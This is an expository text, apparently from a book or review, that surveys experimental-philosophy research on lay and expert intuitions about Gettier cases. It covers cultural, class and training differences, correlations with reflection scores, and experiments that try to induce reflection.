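The researchers had expected the East Asian result. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. A Gettier case closely resembles an ordinary case of knowledge and differs mainly in what makes the belief true, so someone who goes by similarity should be more willing to say that Bob knows. Weinberg and his co-authors had made no such prediction for the students with family roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. They had collected those students' answers along the way and set them aside, and analysed them only after seeing the East Asian result.

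The East Asian students were not generally more willing than the Western students to say that someone "knows" something. In another story, a rock hits Charles on the head and changes his brain so that he always judges the temperature correctly, though he has no idea that he can do this. Of 25 East Asian students, 12% said that Charles really knows the temperature, compared with 32% of 189 Western students. The students also did not seem to take "knows" to mean "feels sure", since hardly anyone in any group said that a man with a "special feeling" about a coin toss knew how the coin would land.

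Weinberg, Nichols and Stich concluded that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions about knowledge may be describing only the intuitions of their own culture. They called this "ethno-epistemology". They also considered the objection that only reflective answers matter. They admitted that they had not tested such answers, although many students had written explanations on their forms. But they saw no reason to expect reflection to remove the difference. If two groups attend to different features of a story, thinking longer might even push their answers further apart.

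A sample of 23 East Asian students was small for such a broad conclusion. If two of the 13 who credited Bob with knowledge had answered the other way, the majority would have disappeared. The gap between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the researchers had tried several stories on several groups, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison would show a gap by chance. The South Asian result is even weaker evidence, because nobody had predicted it.

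### The difference fails to reappear

Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the car study and reported in 2015 that they found no evidence of a cross-cultural difference. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Hamid Seyedsayamdost collected data from two online and two in-person sources and could not reproduce the differences between ethnic groups either.

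The original gap between Western and East Asian students was 31 percentage points. A small study can miss a real effect, but one that large should be fairly easy to find again. Because it did not appear in independent samples, the most likely explanation of the first result is chance.

The car story has produced fairly consistent results elsewhere. Boudewijn de Bruin, in *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, found that 17% of 263 British respondents said that Bob really knows. De Bruin cites 14% of 58 respondents in Kim and Yuan's study. Both figures are lower than the 26% among Western students at Rutgers. Most people who read this story with the "really knows" wording therefore agree with the philosophers.

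### Four countries and two questions

Surveys outside the United States are better evidence about culture than a comparison of students on one American campus. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States agreed with philosophers about two Gettier cases. Stich had earlier helped start the debate by reporting the opposite.

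Their later work with the hospital and clock cases also covered these four countries, and the results by country are more complicated than the combined figures. The table uses data from Machery and colleagues to show the share of participants who denied knowledge on the plain question and on the second question, which offered "feels like he knows" as an alternative.

| Country and number of participants | Hospital, plain question | Hospital, second question | Clock, plain question | Clock, second question |
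|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (47) | 85% | 96% | 36% | 57% |
| India (69) | 36% | 88% | 28% | 57% |
| Japan (142) | 78% | 89% | 33% | 47% |
| United States (92) | 73% | 86% | 38% | 54% |

On the plain question, India differed from the other three countries, with 64% of Indian participants saying that Paul knew his wife was in hospital. On the second question, large majorities in all four countries denied that he knew. When the same participants went from the plain question to the second, the share denying that Paul knew rose by 52 percentage points in India and by 11 to 13 points in the other countries.

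Machery and colleagues attribute this to translation. The Indian participants answered in Bengali, where the usual word for knowing, *jáná*, does not always mark the difference between knowing something and merely believing it. On this explanation, the plain question meant something slightly different in Bengali than in English. When the second question made the contrast explicit, the Indian participants drew it as readily as everyone else.

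This is plausible, and the size of the change supports it. But more people denied knowledge when asked the second question in every country and for both stories, so its wording may also nudge people towards that answer. Someone who trusts only the plain question could still argue that the Indian participants see the hospital case differently. The 61% of South Asian students at Rutgers who credited Bob with knowledge are weak support for this, because there were only 23 students and the result wasn't predicted. Bengali can't explain that result, though, since the Rutgers questionnaire was in English.

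The four samples were also quite different. The Brazilians were at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, the Americans were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the Japanese were recruited at universities and in public places, so gaps between countries may partly reflect who took part. Agreement between countries is harder to explain this way, but most participants outside the United States came through universities, so the survey provides little evidence about people with less schooling.

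Answers differed more between the two stories than between countries. In Brazil, Japan and the United States, the share of people who said the character lacked knowledge on the plain question was 35 to 49 percentage points lower for the clock case than for the hospital case. For the clock case, the four countries differed by at most 11 points on either question.

### Social class without schooling

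Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had also reported differences between social classes, after approaching adults near shops in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and offering them McDonald's gift certificates. Two stories produced a difference, and neither was a Gettier case. In one, Pat sees a zebra at the zoo from too far away to tell it from a cleverly disguised mule, though nobody has disguised anything. Of the 24 people in the lower-class group, 33% said that Pat really knows it is a zebra, compared with 12% of the 34 in the higher-class group. Pat's story resembles the version of Emma's story in which nothing goes wrong but the reader learns that she couldn't recognise a fake. At most, the result suggested that the higher-class group took remote possibilities of error more seriously.

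The groups also had little to do with class as sociologists understand it. The researchers put people with at least a year of college in the higher group and people who had never attended college in the lower group. De Bruin points out that any difference might therefore come from education. A philosopher could then say that college had trained people to think more carefully about the story.

To separate class from education, de Bruin used the Great British Class Survey, which measures class without counting education. It gives each person six scores. Two are for income and for savings and property, two are for the number and average status of the occupations among the person's acquaintances, and two are for cultural activities, one covering activities like opera and museums and the other computer games and gigs. A statistical method called latent class analysis then identifies clusters of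 people with similar scores and assigns each person to the cluster they most probably belong to. The sociologists who designed the survey found seven classes, from a wealthy elite to a "precariat" with little money and few social contacts.

De Bruin ran three surveys, two in Britain and one in the United States. The largest recruited 2,824 British residents and kept 1,664 after removing people who failed comprehension questions, had taken part in a similar experiment, or were excluded for other reasons. Each person read one of seven stories. Three were Gettier cases, including Peter's watch and Bob's car, and the other four were ordinary cases of knowledge or false belief.

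In this survey, de Bruin compared every pair of classes on each story and on several groups of stories, for a total of 252 comparisons. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, 11 passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 12 or 13 expected by chance. The other two surveys found no class differences either.

Most of the stories had about 200 to 300 readers each, spread over seven social classes, so a small difference between classes on a single story could have gone undetected. The tests that pooled all the stories were much more sensitive, so class is unlikely to have a large effect on these answers.

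The results for education were less consistent. De Bruin recorded education in Britain at seven levels, from basic school qualifications to a doctorate. De Bruin found effects in some surveys but not others, and declined to conclude that education makes a difference. If years of study reliably led people to deny knowledge in Gettier cases, the effect should have appeared more consistently in surveys of this size.

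### Philosophers and other academics

General education may be the wrong thing to look at if what matters is the kind of thinking philosophers do. Starmans and Friedman, who wrote the story about Peter's watch, followed up in 2020 with a survey of 204 philosophers, 1,581 academics from seven other disciplines and 336 lay people.

The academics outside philosophy answered much more like the lay people than like the philosophers. Lay people and these academics both attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers denied it. Both also became much less willing to attribute knowledge when the story included a reminder that the person could be mistaken, but this did not affect the philosophers. Overall, though, the academics outside philosophy were the most sceptical of the three groups.

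Comparing philosophers with academics in other fields tests whether philosophers deny knowledge in Gettier cases just because they are more reflective. Other academics also check evidence and question first impressions for a living. If reflectiveness alone led people to deny knowledge in Gettier cases, a biologist or a historian should answer more like a philosopher than a lay person does. Starmans and Friedman found no such effect specific to Gettier cases. The academics were more reluctant than lay people to attribute knowledge, but this was true in ordinary cases too.

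One weakness of the test is that it compares professions rather than reflection scores. Philosophers may be more reflective than other academics, and perhaps only very reflective people notice the problem with a Gettier case. But then reflection would have to make almost no difference between lay people and other academics, and a large difference between those academics and philosophers. It seems simpler to suppose that philosophers differ in some other way, most obviously in having studied Gettier cases.

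Starmans and Friedman suggested that philosophers might be in an echo chamber, with their own concept of knowledge. *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, a reply from the same year, points to the results for the false-belief stories. No philosophers said that a person with a false belief knew, but 29% of the other academics and 52% of the lay people did. The 29% figure is especially odd because only 39% of the other academics attributed knowledge when the belief was true and justified. According to the reply, philosophers have grasped that knowledge requires truth and many other people haven't, so there is little reason to trust the others' judgments about harder cases.

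This argument is partly convincing, because if a group scarcely distinguishes true beliefs from false ones on a given question, its answers about Gettier cases are hard to interpret. But the wording probably explains much of the problem. Starmans and Friedman, citing work by Wesley Buckwalter, suggest that people who say someone "knows" a falsehood don't mean it literally, and will readily say that the person "only thinks she knows" if given that option. When the original watch experiment offered that option, few people credited Peter with knowing something false. So lay people seem to understand that knowledge requires truth, but use the word "know" loosely. This loose usage may also explain some of the gap between philosophers and everyone else on Gettier cases.

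Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found a similar contrast in 2016 when they compared experts in epistemology with lay people. In one story, 3.8% of the experts agreed that a girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8% of the lay people. They also used stories modelled on the "fake barn" case, in which someone looks at the one real barn in an area full of convincing façades. Emma, who picks the one real diamond from a tray of fakes, is in the same position. Textbooks commonly report broad agreement that the person looking at the barn doesn't know there is a barn, but on average both the experts and the lay people tended to say that the person in such a story does know.

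Philosophers' answers therefore also depend on the case. "The philosophers' answer" fairly describes what philosophers think about the clock or the hospital, but for stories about lookalikes it may describe what textbooks say better than what philosophers think.

### Training or selection

Philosophers might answer differently from other people because of what they learned, because of who chose to study philosophy, or because students who disagreed with their teachers gave up the subject. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish these explanations.

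Researchers at the University of Warsaw therefore followed 226 undergraduates in philosophy or cognitive science, questioning them up to seven times over three and a half years. In one of the ten cases, Bob's car, each student said whether Bob knew and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a "yes" as positive and a "no" as negative, so scores ran from –5 (a confident denial of knowledge) to +5 (a confident attribution).

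At the start, the philosophy and cognitive science students gave similar answers, and most students in both groups denied that Bob knew. During the first semester, the philosophy students discussed Gettier cases in their epistemology course. By the second survey, their average score had fallen by about 2.3 points relative to that of the cognitive science students, whose answers hardly changed. The same happened with the fake barn case, which the course also covered. The philosophy students' answers to the story about Charles and the temperature, which the course did not cover, changed much less.

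Selection explains little of this. The groups initially gave similar answers to the car story, and students who later left the study had at first answered much like those who stayed. However, the Warsaw researchers could not observe who goes on to a doctorate and an academic post, and selection may have a larger effect at that stage.

A general gain in reflectiveness doesn't explain the results well either, since it should also have changed students' verdicts on the cases that nobody taught. The Warsaw researchers think it more likely that students adopted the standard verdict on each case as they learned it. But the epistemology lecturers said they took care that everyone understood these cases, and a student who has had a case explained may see for the first time why the belief is true only by luck. The survey can't distinguish students who now understand a case from those who have memorised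 the answer.

The *Not Esoteric* reply had proposed a related experiment in which academics from other fields would receive philosophical training, or read arguments for and against attributing knowledge, before judging the cases. Asking them to assess the arguments as well might help show whether their judgments reflected understanding or deference.

Jonathan Livengood and colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to more than 4,000 people and reported in 2010 that those with philosophical training scored higher than others with the same level of education. They could not say whether philosophy had made these people more reflective or had attracted people who already were.

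Prinzing and Vazquez later reviewed the evidence and confirmed that philosophers are on average more reflective, more open-minded and better at logical reasoning than other people. They found no good evidence that studying philosophy had caused these differences, but their preliminary data suggested that training might account for some and selection for others. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* presents stronger evidence for training, from the records of more than half a million American undergraduates. Those records cover verbal and logical reasoning and intellectual habits such as curiosity, but not answers to Gettier cases.

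These differences can make reflection seem to affect whether people deny knowledge even when it doesn't. In an invented example, a survey includes 100 philosophers, of whom 90% deny knowledge, and 100 other people, of whom 50% do. 80 of the philosophers and 30 of the others score high on the CRT, but within each group the score makes no difference to the answer. Among the 110 high scorers, 72 philosophers and 15 others deny knowledge, which is 79%. Among the 90 low scorers, 18 philosophers and 35 others do, which is 59%. The high scorers are 20 points more likely to deny knowledge only because more of them are philosophers.

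The remedy is to compare people with similar amounts of philosophical training. Byrd did this kind of analysis for a range of philosophical views, in two studies with 1,299 lay people and philosophers in total. People with higher reflection scores were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, for example. But most links between reflection and philosophical views were no longer detectable once Byrd controlled for other differences between participants, such as education and personality.

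## Surveys that correlate reflection scores with knowledge denial

Comparing philosophers with other academics tests reflection only indirectly, because the participants don't solve reflection puzzles. Machery and colleagues measured each participant's reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in their 24-site survey, the largest study to combine the test with a Gettier case. People who solved more of the CRT puzzles were more likely to deny that Paul, in the Gettier case, knew his wife was in hospital. The link is clear but moderate, and several explanations are consistent with the results.

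### One story at 24 sites

The researchers recruited 2,838 people in 23 countries (counting Hong Kong as one), using 17 languages. Some were students earning course credit, some were volunteers, and others took part for a small payment. Most answered online or on paper. In Colombia, the researchers worked with the Nasa, an indigenous people, and read the survey aloud. Everyone went through the same steps in the same order:

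1. They read the hospital case and answered an easy check question: at ten o'clock, was Paul's wife in a hospital or in a movie theatre?
2. They answered the plain question, rated how justified Paul was, and answered the second question, which contrasts knowing with only thinking one knows. After both answers about knowledge, they said how certain they were.
3. They read four more philosophical stories, none of them about knowledge, and a decision problem.
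4. They took the CRT, a further reasoning puzzle, the Need for Cognition scale (NFC), a questionnaire on how much they need structure in their lives, and a ten-item personality inventory.

The survey sensibly asked about Paul's story before presenting the trick puzzles, so the puzzles could not affect those answers. Trick puzzles can make people wary, and opening with them may change the answers a survey is meant to explain.

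The researchers then excluded about a fifth of the participants, leaving 2,230. They removed anyone under 18, anyone who got the check question wrong or skipped it, and anyone who rated Paul's belief as unjustified. People who chose the neutral midpoint stayed in. The justification question came after the plain question, so some people who had just denied that Paul knew may have rated his belief as unjustified to be consistent. Excluding them would make the overall rate of denial a little too low, but it wouldn't obviously create a link with CRT scores.

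### What the regression compares

Simply comparing high scorers with low scorers could be misleading, as in the invented example with philosophers. People in one country might do well on the puzzles and also happen to speak a language whose word for "know" has a stricter meaning.

To deal with this, Machery and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers from several factors at once. It fits an equation of the form

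log(odds of denying knowledge) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the participant, such as age or having a CRT score of 3, and each *b* is the weight that makes the equation fit the answers best. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio. For a CRT score of 3 on the plain question, *b* is 0.71, and *e*^0.71 is about 2.03. So the odds of denying knowledge are about twice as high for someone who solved all three puzzles as for someone who solved none, if the two are alike on everything else in the equation.

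The regression controlled for site, age, gender, the other reasoning puzzle, need for cognition, need for structure and five personality traits. Controlling for site matters most because it means the regression in effect compares high and low scorers who answered in the same place and usually in the same language. The regression did not control for education, philosophical training or skill with numbers.

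| CRT score, compared with a score of 0 | Odds ratio, plain question | Odds ratio, second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 (0.995 to 1.66) | 1.58 (1.17 to 2.15) |
| 2 | 1.82 (1.37 to 2.42) | 2.86 (1.97 to 4.15) |
| 3 | 2.03 (1.51 to 2.72) | 2.73 (1.85 to 4.04) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. (Machery and colleagues print 1.23 for the first entry, but the weight beside it, 0.25, gives 1.28, which also fits the interval.) For scores of 2 and 3, every interval lies well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation. Most of the increase comes between scores of 0 and 2. People who solved all three puzzles were not clearly different from people who solved two.

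The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers given with more than 66% certainty. The odds ratios for a score of 3 were then 1.89 and 2.92, so the link does not depend on guesses by people who were unsure.

### From odds to percentages

Turning these odds ratios into percentages requires a starting point, as it did for the Darrel replication. Suppose that 50% of the people with a score of 0 deny knowledge on the plain question:

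- Their odds are 50/50, which is 1.
- Multiplying by 2.03 gives odds of 2.03 for people with a score of 3.
- Odds of 2.03 correspond to 2.03/(1 + 2.03), or about 67%.

For the second question, on which more people deny knowledge, suppose instead that 70% of zero scorers do:

- Their odds are 70/30, or about 2.33.
- Multiplying by 2.73 gives about 6.37.
- That corresponds to 6.37/(1 + 6.37), or about 86%.

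The 50% and 70% starting points are illustrative, not measured. They give a gap of 17 points on the first question and 16 on the second. The gaps are similar, even though the second odds ratio is considerably larger, because there is less room above 70% than above 50%. The confidence intervals put the higher percentage between 60% and 73% on the first question and between 81% and 90% on the second.

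That is a large gap for a survey question, but reflection scores don't cleanly separate people who deny knowledge from people who grant it. In the first example, half of those who solve none of the reflection problems deny knowledge, as most philosophers do, and a third of those who solve all of them do not.

### The measures that predicted little

If reflection is what links the CRT to knowledge denial, other measures of reflection should show the link too. The results here were disappointing.

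The further reasoning puzzle tested "disjunctive thinking", which means working through each possibility without knowing which one is true. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Many people instead reply that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

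Machery and colleagues used their own adaptation of a test by the psychologist Eldar Shafir. People who failed and people who passed gave almost the same answers about Paul, with odds ratios of 1.02 on the plain question and 1.07 on the second. A single puzzle is a crude measure, so this doesn't refute the idea that reflection matters. But the confidence interval on the plain question, 0.83 to 1.26, excludes an effect the size of the CRT's.

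The NFC was a slightly better predictor. On the plain question, each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds of denying knowledge by 1.06, well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.55). On the second question the ratio was 1.27, just below the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.04). But the regression tested 13 weights for each question, not counting those for the sites, so at least one *p*-value this low would be unsurprising even if none of these factors mattered. The results for CRT scores of 2 and 3 (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but the NFC result would not.

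The NFC might have predicted more if the CRT had not been in the same regression. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reflection, scores on the two consistently correlate. When a regression contains two overlapping measures, each coefficient reflects only what that measure predicts beyond the other. But people's liking for effortful thinking seems to add little once their CRT scores are known.

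Together, a person's site, age, gender, personality and reflection scores only weakly predict what that person will say about Paul. Machery and colleagues report a Nagelkerke R² of 0.123 for the plain question and 0.169 for the second. This statistic measures how much the fitted equation improves on one that ignores every fact about the participants, from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (perfect prediction).

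But a low R² is compatible with a real difference between groups. If 50% of one group and 67% of another group of equal size deny knowledge, as in the example above, group membership gives a Nagelkerke R² of only about 0.04, because individual answers remain hard to predict from it.

### Site, gender, age and personality

The differences between sites were larger than those between CRT scores. Machery and colleagues compared each site with France, where most people said Paul had knowledge when asked the plain question. The odds of denying knowledge were 4.51 times as high in Brazil as in France, 3.72 times as high in the United Kingdom, and 0.87 times as high in Iran. Brazil's odds were therefore about five times Iran's, whereas a perfect CRT score was associated with a doubling of the odds.

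On the plain question, a statistically reliable majority denied knowledge at six sites (Portugal, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea). A reliable majority granted it at five others (France, Italy, Lebanon, Iran and the Bedouin sample in Israel). The remaining 13 sites had no reliable majority. Translation can't account for all of this variation. Participants in Lebanon and the United Kingdom both answered in English, yet the odds of denial were about four and a half times as high in the United Kingdom. The Lebanese participants were students and the British ones were not, so differences between sites may reflect how the researchers recruited people as well as where those people live.

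Answers to the second question differed much less between sites. At 23 of the 24 sites, a clear majority, usually about 70% to 90%, denied that Paul knew. Among the Nasa, three quarters denied it. The exception was the Bedouin sample, in which only 19 people answered the question, too few to support a conclusion.

Men and women gave the same answers. The odds ratio for gender on the plain question was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.21. Inspired by a reported gender difference on Gettier cases, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich had suggested that gender differences in judgments about philosophical cases might help explain why so few women become professional philosophers. Later teams did not find the reported difference, but their samples had fewer than 140 people each. Machery and colleagues had more than 2,000, enough to detect a fairly small difference.

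Age made no detectable difference on the plain question. On the second question, each extra year multiplied the odds of denial by 0.99 (*p* = 0.04). Over 60 years, this multiplies the odds by 0.99^60, or about 0.55, so if 80% of 18-year-olds denied knowledge, about 69% of 78-year-olds would. The result is close to the significance threshold and needs a replication before anyone relies on it.

Personality also predicted knowledge denial. More conscientious people were less likely to deny knowledge, and each point on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of denial by 0.89 on the plain question and 0.88 on the second. On the second question, people who were more open to new experiences denied knowledge more often, while more emotionally stable people denied it less often. Each point of emotional stability multiplied the odds by 0.83. Moving six points, from the bottom of that scale to the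 top, would multiply them by about 0.33 (0.83^6), which would lower a denial rate of 80% to 57%. That is a bigger drop than the one between a perfect CRT score and a score of 0, but hardly anyone is at the far ends of a personality scale, while CRT scores of 0 and 3 are common.

Machery and colleagues admit that they don't know why these traits should matter. They argue that if we have no reason to prefer conscientious people's judgments to other people's, or the reverse, we should suspend judgment. But they treat the CRT result as a sign that people who say Paul knows are making a performance error, a slip in processing the story. The two correlations have the same form, so treating one as a sign of error and the other as a reason for doubt requires some independent ground for trusting people who are good at the puzzles.

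### What else could produce the link

The survey's most serious limitation is that Paul's story was the only one about knowledge, with no ordinary case of knowledge for comparison. High scorers may have denied that Paul knew because they noticed he was right by luck, or because they use the word "know" sparingly and would have denied it even if the patient had been his wife. The second explanation is plausible, since the academics whom Starmans and Friedman surveyed were more reluctant than lay people to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases as well. A matched story in which the hospital has the right Mary Jones would have distinguished between the two explanations.

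High scorers may also have read the story more carefully. Byrd notes in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* that tests of reflection partly measure reading comprehension. The check question asked only whether Paul's wife was in a hospital or a movie theatre, and someone could answer it correctly without having noticed that the patient at University Hospital was a stranger. Such a reader would think that Paul had phoned a hospital, learned that his wife was there, and therefore knew it. If people with low CRT scores missed this detail more often, they would grant knowledge more often, even if they had the same idea of knowledge as everyone else and applied it just as thoughtfully. A careful reader also has a second reason to answer "no", because Paul is driving to the wrong hospital.

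Philosophical training is a less likely explanation. In the invented example, 90% of philosophers and 50% of other people deny knowledge, whatever their CRT scores. At those rates, a 17-point gap between people with scores of 3 and 0 would require the share of philosophers to be more than 40 percentage points higher among the top scorers (17 divided by the 40-point difference between philosophers and other people). Many of the participants were not even students, so the sample probably contained far too few philosophers.

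It is also unclear whether the link between reflection and knowledge denial holds everywhere. The regression estimated one average effect of CRT scores across all the sites, and many samples were too small to check separately. The Mongolian sample, for example, had 33 people. Byrd's review reports that the well-known link between reflection and disbelief in God appeared in some countries but not in others, so the link with knowledge denial may also vary.

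Other data offer some support. Byrd lists a 2021 dataset, which he reported with Simon Cullen, as a second case in which better reflection scores predicted knowledge denial. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 13*, Byrd more recently reported the same tendency for the broken clock, a story without the wrong-hospital complication. But Kneer and colleagues found no reliable link between answers to a clock case and scores on the Rational-Experiential Inventory (REI), a self-report questionnaire. So far, puzzle scores have predicted knowledge denial better than people's descriptions of themselves have.

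### Are reflective people less easily swayed?

Reflection might matter to philosophy even if it didn't change what people answer on average. Experimental philosophers have found that judgments about cases shift with features that ought to be irrelevant, and they take this as a reason to distrust the method of cases. Some philosophers, including Kirk Ludwig and Antti Kauppinen, reply that only careful judgments count and that surveys collect hasty ones. If this reply, known as the reflection defence, is right, irrelevant features should sway reflective people less, whichever answer they favour.

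The order of the stories is one such feature. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) used the "Truetemp" case, about a man with the same unexplained knack for temperatures as Charles, whom the rock hit on the head. The philosopher Keith Lehrer had offered the case as evidence against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced in a reliable way. Swain and colleagues found that people were less willing to say that the man knew the temperature if they had first read about a clear case of knowledge than if they read his story first. His situation is the same in either order, so at least some of these people must have been responding to something other than the facts of the case.

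To test whether reflection protects against order effects, researchers have to measure the effect separately among high and low scorers and compare the two. A correlation between scores and answers is not enough. If the order shifted low scorers' answers by 20 points and high scorers' by 5, reflection would seem to help.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues studied this question in 2012. According to Kneer and colleagues' summary of that study and related work, the researchers measured reflection with the NFC and the CRT, and looked at sensitivity to factors such as presentation order, priming by earlier material, and font. Higher scores on either measure were not associated with lower sensitivity. Weinberg and colleagues suggested that reflective people may instead make somewhat different errors from other people, which would not help defenders of the method.

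A null result of this kind is weaker than it sounds, because differences between effects are hard to measure. Take a survey of 400 people, with half in each order and about half denying knowledge. The standard error of the order effect, a measure of how far chance typically throws the estimate off, is

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. Now split the sample into equal groups of high and low scorers, which leaves 100 people in each of four cells. The standard error of the difference between their two order effects is

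√(4 × 0.25/100) = 0.10

or 10 points. If the order shifted low scorers by 10 points and high scorers not at all, a survey of that size would usually miss the difference. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people. So these studies count against the idea that reflection gives strong protection against large effects, but it could still give some.

Mikkel Gerken and James Beebe's *Knowledge in and out of Contrast* (2016) examined a different influence on knowledge judgments, the alternative that a knowledge claim mentions. Suppose a detective has established that Peter robbed a jewellery shop but not what he took. People are more willing to agree that the detective knows that Peter *rather than anyone else* stole the rubies than that the detective knows that Peter stole the rubies *rather than anything else*. Yet both claims seem to attribute knowledge of the same fact, that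 Peter stole the rubies.

Contrastivists conclude that knowledge is always knowledge of one thing rather than another, and that the two sentences therefore make different claims. Gerken and Beebe argue against this, partly because attributions of mere belief show a similar pattern. They favour a "focal bias" account, on which people sometimes fail to process relevant facts adequately because of how a sentence presents them. This account fits the wider view Gerken defends in *On the Cognitive Bases of Knowledge Ascriptions*, that merely bringing an alternative to mind does not change whether someone knows.

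If the effect comes from inadequate processing, people who process more carefully should show less of it. Gerken and Beebe therefore expected participants with high CRT scores to be less susceptible to it. According to Kneer and colleagues, Gerken and Beebe found no such correlation.

This counts against the reflection defence only if the contrast effect is a mistake. If contrastivists are right, people who respond to the contrast understand the sentences correctly, and there is nothing for reflection to correct. Similarly, in 2011 Ángel Pinillos and colleagues found that people with higher CRT scores were less prone to the Knobe effect, the tendency to call an action's bad side effects intentional but not its good ones. Kneer and colleagues reply that this supports the reflection defence only if the Knobe effect is a bias, and philosophers disagree about that too.

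Research on decision-making can avoid this problem by using pairs of questions that are plainly equivalent. In the best-known pair, people choose between programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. One version says that a programme will save 200 people, and the other says that 400 will die. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave people problems of this type in 2003. In their first study, each person saw one version, and half had to justify their choices. The wording substantially affected people's choices, and the effect was no smaller among those with high NFC scores or those who had to give reasons.

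In the second study, everyone saw both versions. NFC scores again made no difference to how people answered the first version they saw, so liking to think apparently didn't reduce the effect of the wording there. People with high scores were more consistent across the two versions, apparently because they recognized the second as a question they had already answered.

That difference matters for Gettier surveys, since most participants judge a story without seeing a variant of it. Philosophers routinely compare similar cases, which gives a reflective person much more to reason about. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, because someone who misjudges the first version of a story can be consistent by giving the same wrong answer to the second.

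## Experiments that try to make people more reflective

People who solve more reflection puzzles may deny knowledge more often only because they read more carefully or are better with numbers. If so, asking someone to think again about the stopped clock won't change their answer. Researchers can control only for differences they have measured, and controls can't show the direction of causation.

Random assignment deals with both problems. Researchers randomly choose which participants to encourage to reflect, then give everyone the same story. Careful readers and people who are good at arithmetic end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions. If the encouraged group is more likely to deny that the character knows, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the encouragement probably caused it.

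The size of that difference depends on two things:

change in answers = (increase in reflection) × (effect of reflection on answers)

If the encouragement fails to make anyone reflect more, the first factor is zero, and the answers stay the same even if reflection strongly affects them. A null result is therefore hard to interpret without evidence that the encouragement increased reflection. The equation also assumes that the encouragement affects answers only through reflection, which may not hold. Paying people for the right answer, for example, may lead them to guess which answer the researchers want.

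### Four kinds of encouragement

Kneer and colleagues tested the reflection defence's assumption that reflecting on a case changes people's answers and brings them closer to those of philosophers. They used "reflection" to mean thinking with attention, focus and effort, which is looser than Byrd's definition because it doesn't require reconsidering a first response.

They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to five groups. A control group simply read the story and answered, as in most surveys. The other four groups received different kinds of encouragement:

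- The delay group could not answer until some time had passed, 40 seconds in the case of the clock. The instructions told them to read slowly and carefully and to think about possible variations of the story.
- The payment group expected to earn double if they gave the "right" answer. (The researchers in fact paid everyone in this group double.)
- The reasons group learned before reading the story that they would have to explain their answers in detail.
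- The puzzle group solved a simple mathematical puzzle first.

Kneer and colleagues chose these methods because psychologists and economists had used similar ones to improve people's judgments. In 1980, for example, Asher Koriat and colleagues found that people were less overconfident if they had to list reasons for and against the possible answers before choosing one. A review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who expect to justify a judgment tend to consider more of the relevant information and anticipate objections, but that having to justify a judgment can make some biases worse. Payment improves performance on only some tasks. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had used the same mathematical puzzle.

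Some of the encouragement to reflect was also mild. Participants in the first experiment earned 20 cents, and the payment group could earn another 20 cents by thinking harder. Kneer and colleagues estimated that the delay in three of their other experiments was twice as long as a leisurely reading would take. If the same is true of the delay set by the clock, participants had about 20 seconds left after reading, which they may not have spent thinking.

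### Two experiments with the stopped clock

The story was the one about Wanda and the stopped clock. Lay people disagree about it, so their answers could move in either direction.

After excluding 60 people who failed an attention test or a comprehension question, the researchers had 179 participants, with 32 to 39 in each group. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they denied that Wanda knew the time (*p* = 0.36). But payment and giving reasons seemed to bring people's answers slightly closer to those of philosophers, so the researchers repeated those two conditions and the control condition with 264 new participants.

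This time the groups differed, but in the opposite direction. People in the payment group were more likely than the control group to say that Wanda knew the time (*p* = 0.004). People in the reasons group were also more likely to say so, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.15). The researchers report test statistics and a graph instead of exact percentages, but the statistics can be used to calculate the approximate gaps. With 93 people in both the payment and control groups, the reported chi-squared value of 8.1 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap for the reasons group is about 10 points.

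The 20-point gap is large, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. In the first experiment, the same method seemed to have the opposite effect. Kneer and colleagues also made 18 such comparisons across their five experiments. A strict correction for that many would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003, which this result narrowly misses. The researchers had no ready explanation for the reversal and thought it might be random variation. Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with reflection. People who expect to earn money for the "right" answer may think the question tests whether they followed the story, in which the clock showed three and it was three o'clock.

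The researchers also checked whether people's answers correlated with how long they took to respond and with their scores on a ten-item version of the Rational-Experiential Inventory (REI), which they completed afterwards. A high REI score means that a person claims to rely on analysis. Correlations run from –1 to 1, and a positive one here means that people who took longer, or who reported relying more on analysis, denied knowledge more often.

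| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 179 | 264 |
| Difference between groups | *p* = 0.36 | *p* = 0.017 |
| Correlation between response time and knowledge denial | 0.02 (*p* = 0.85) | 0.02 (*p* = 0.77) |
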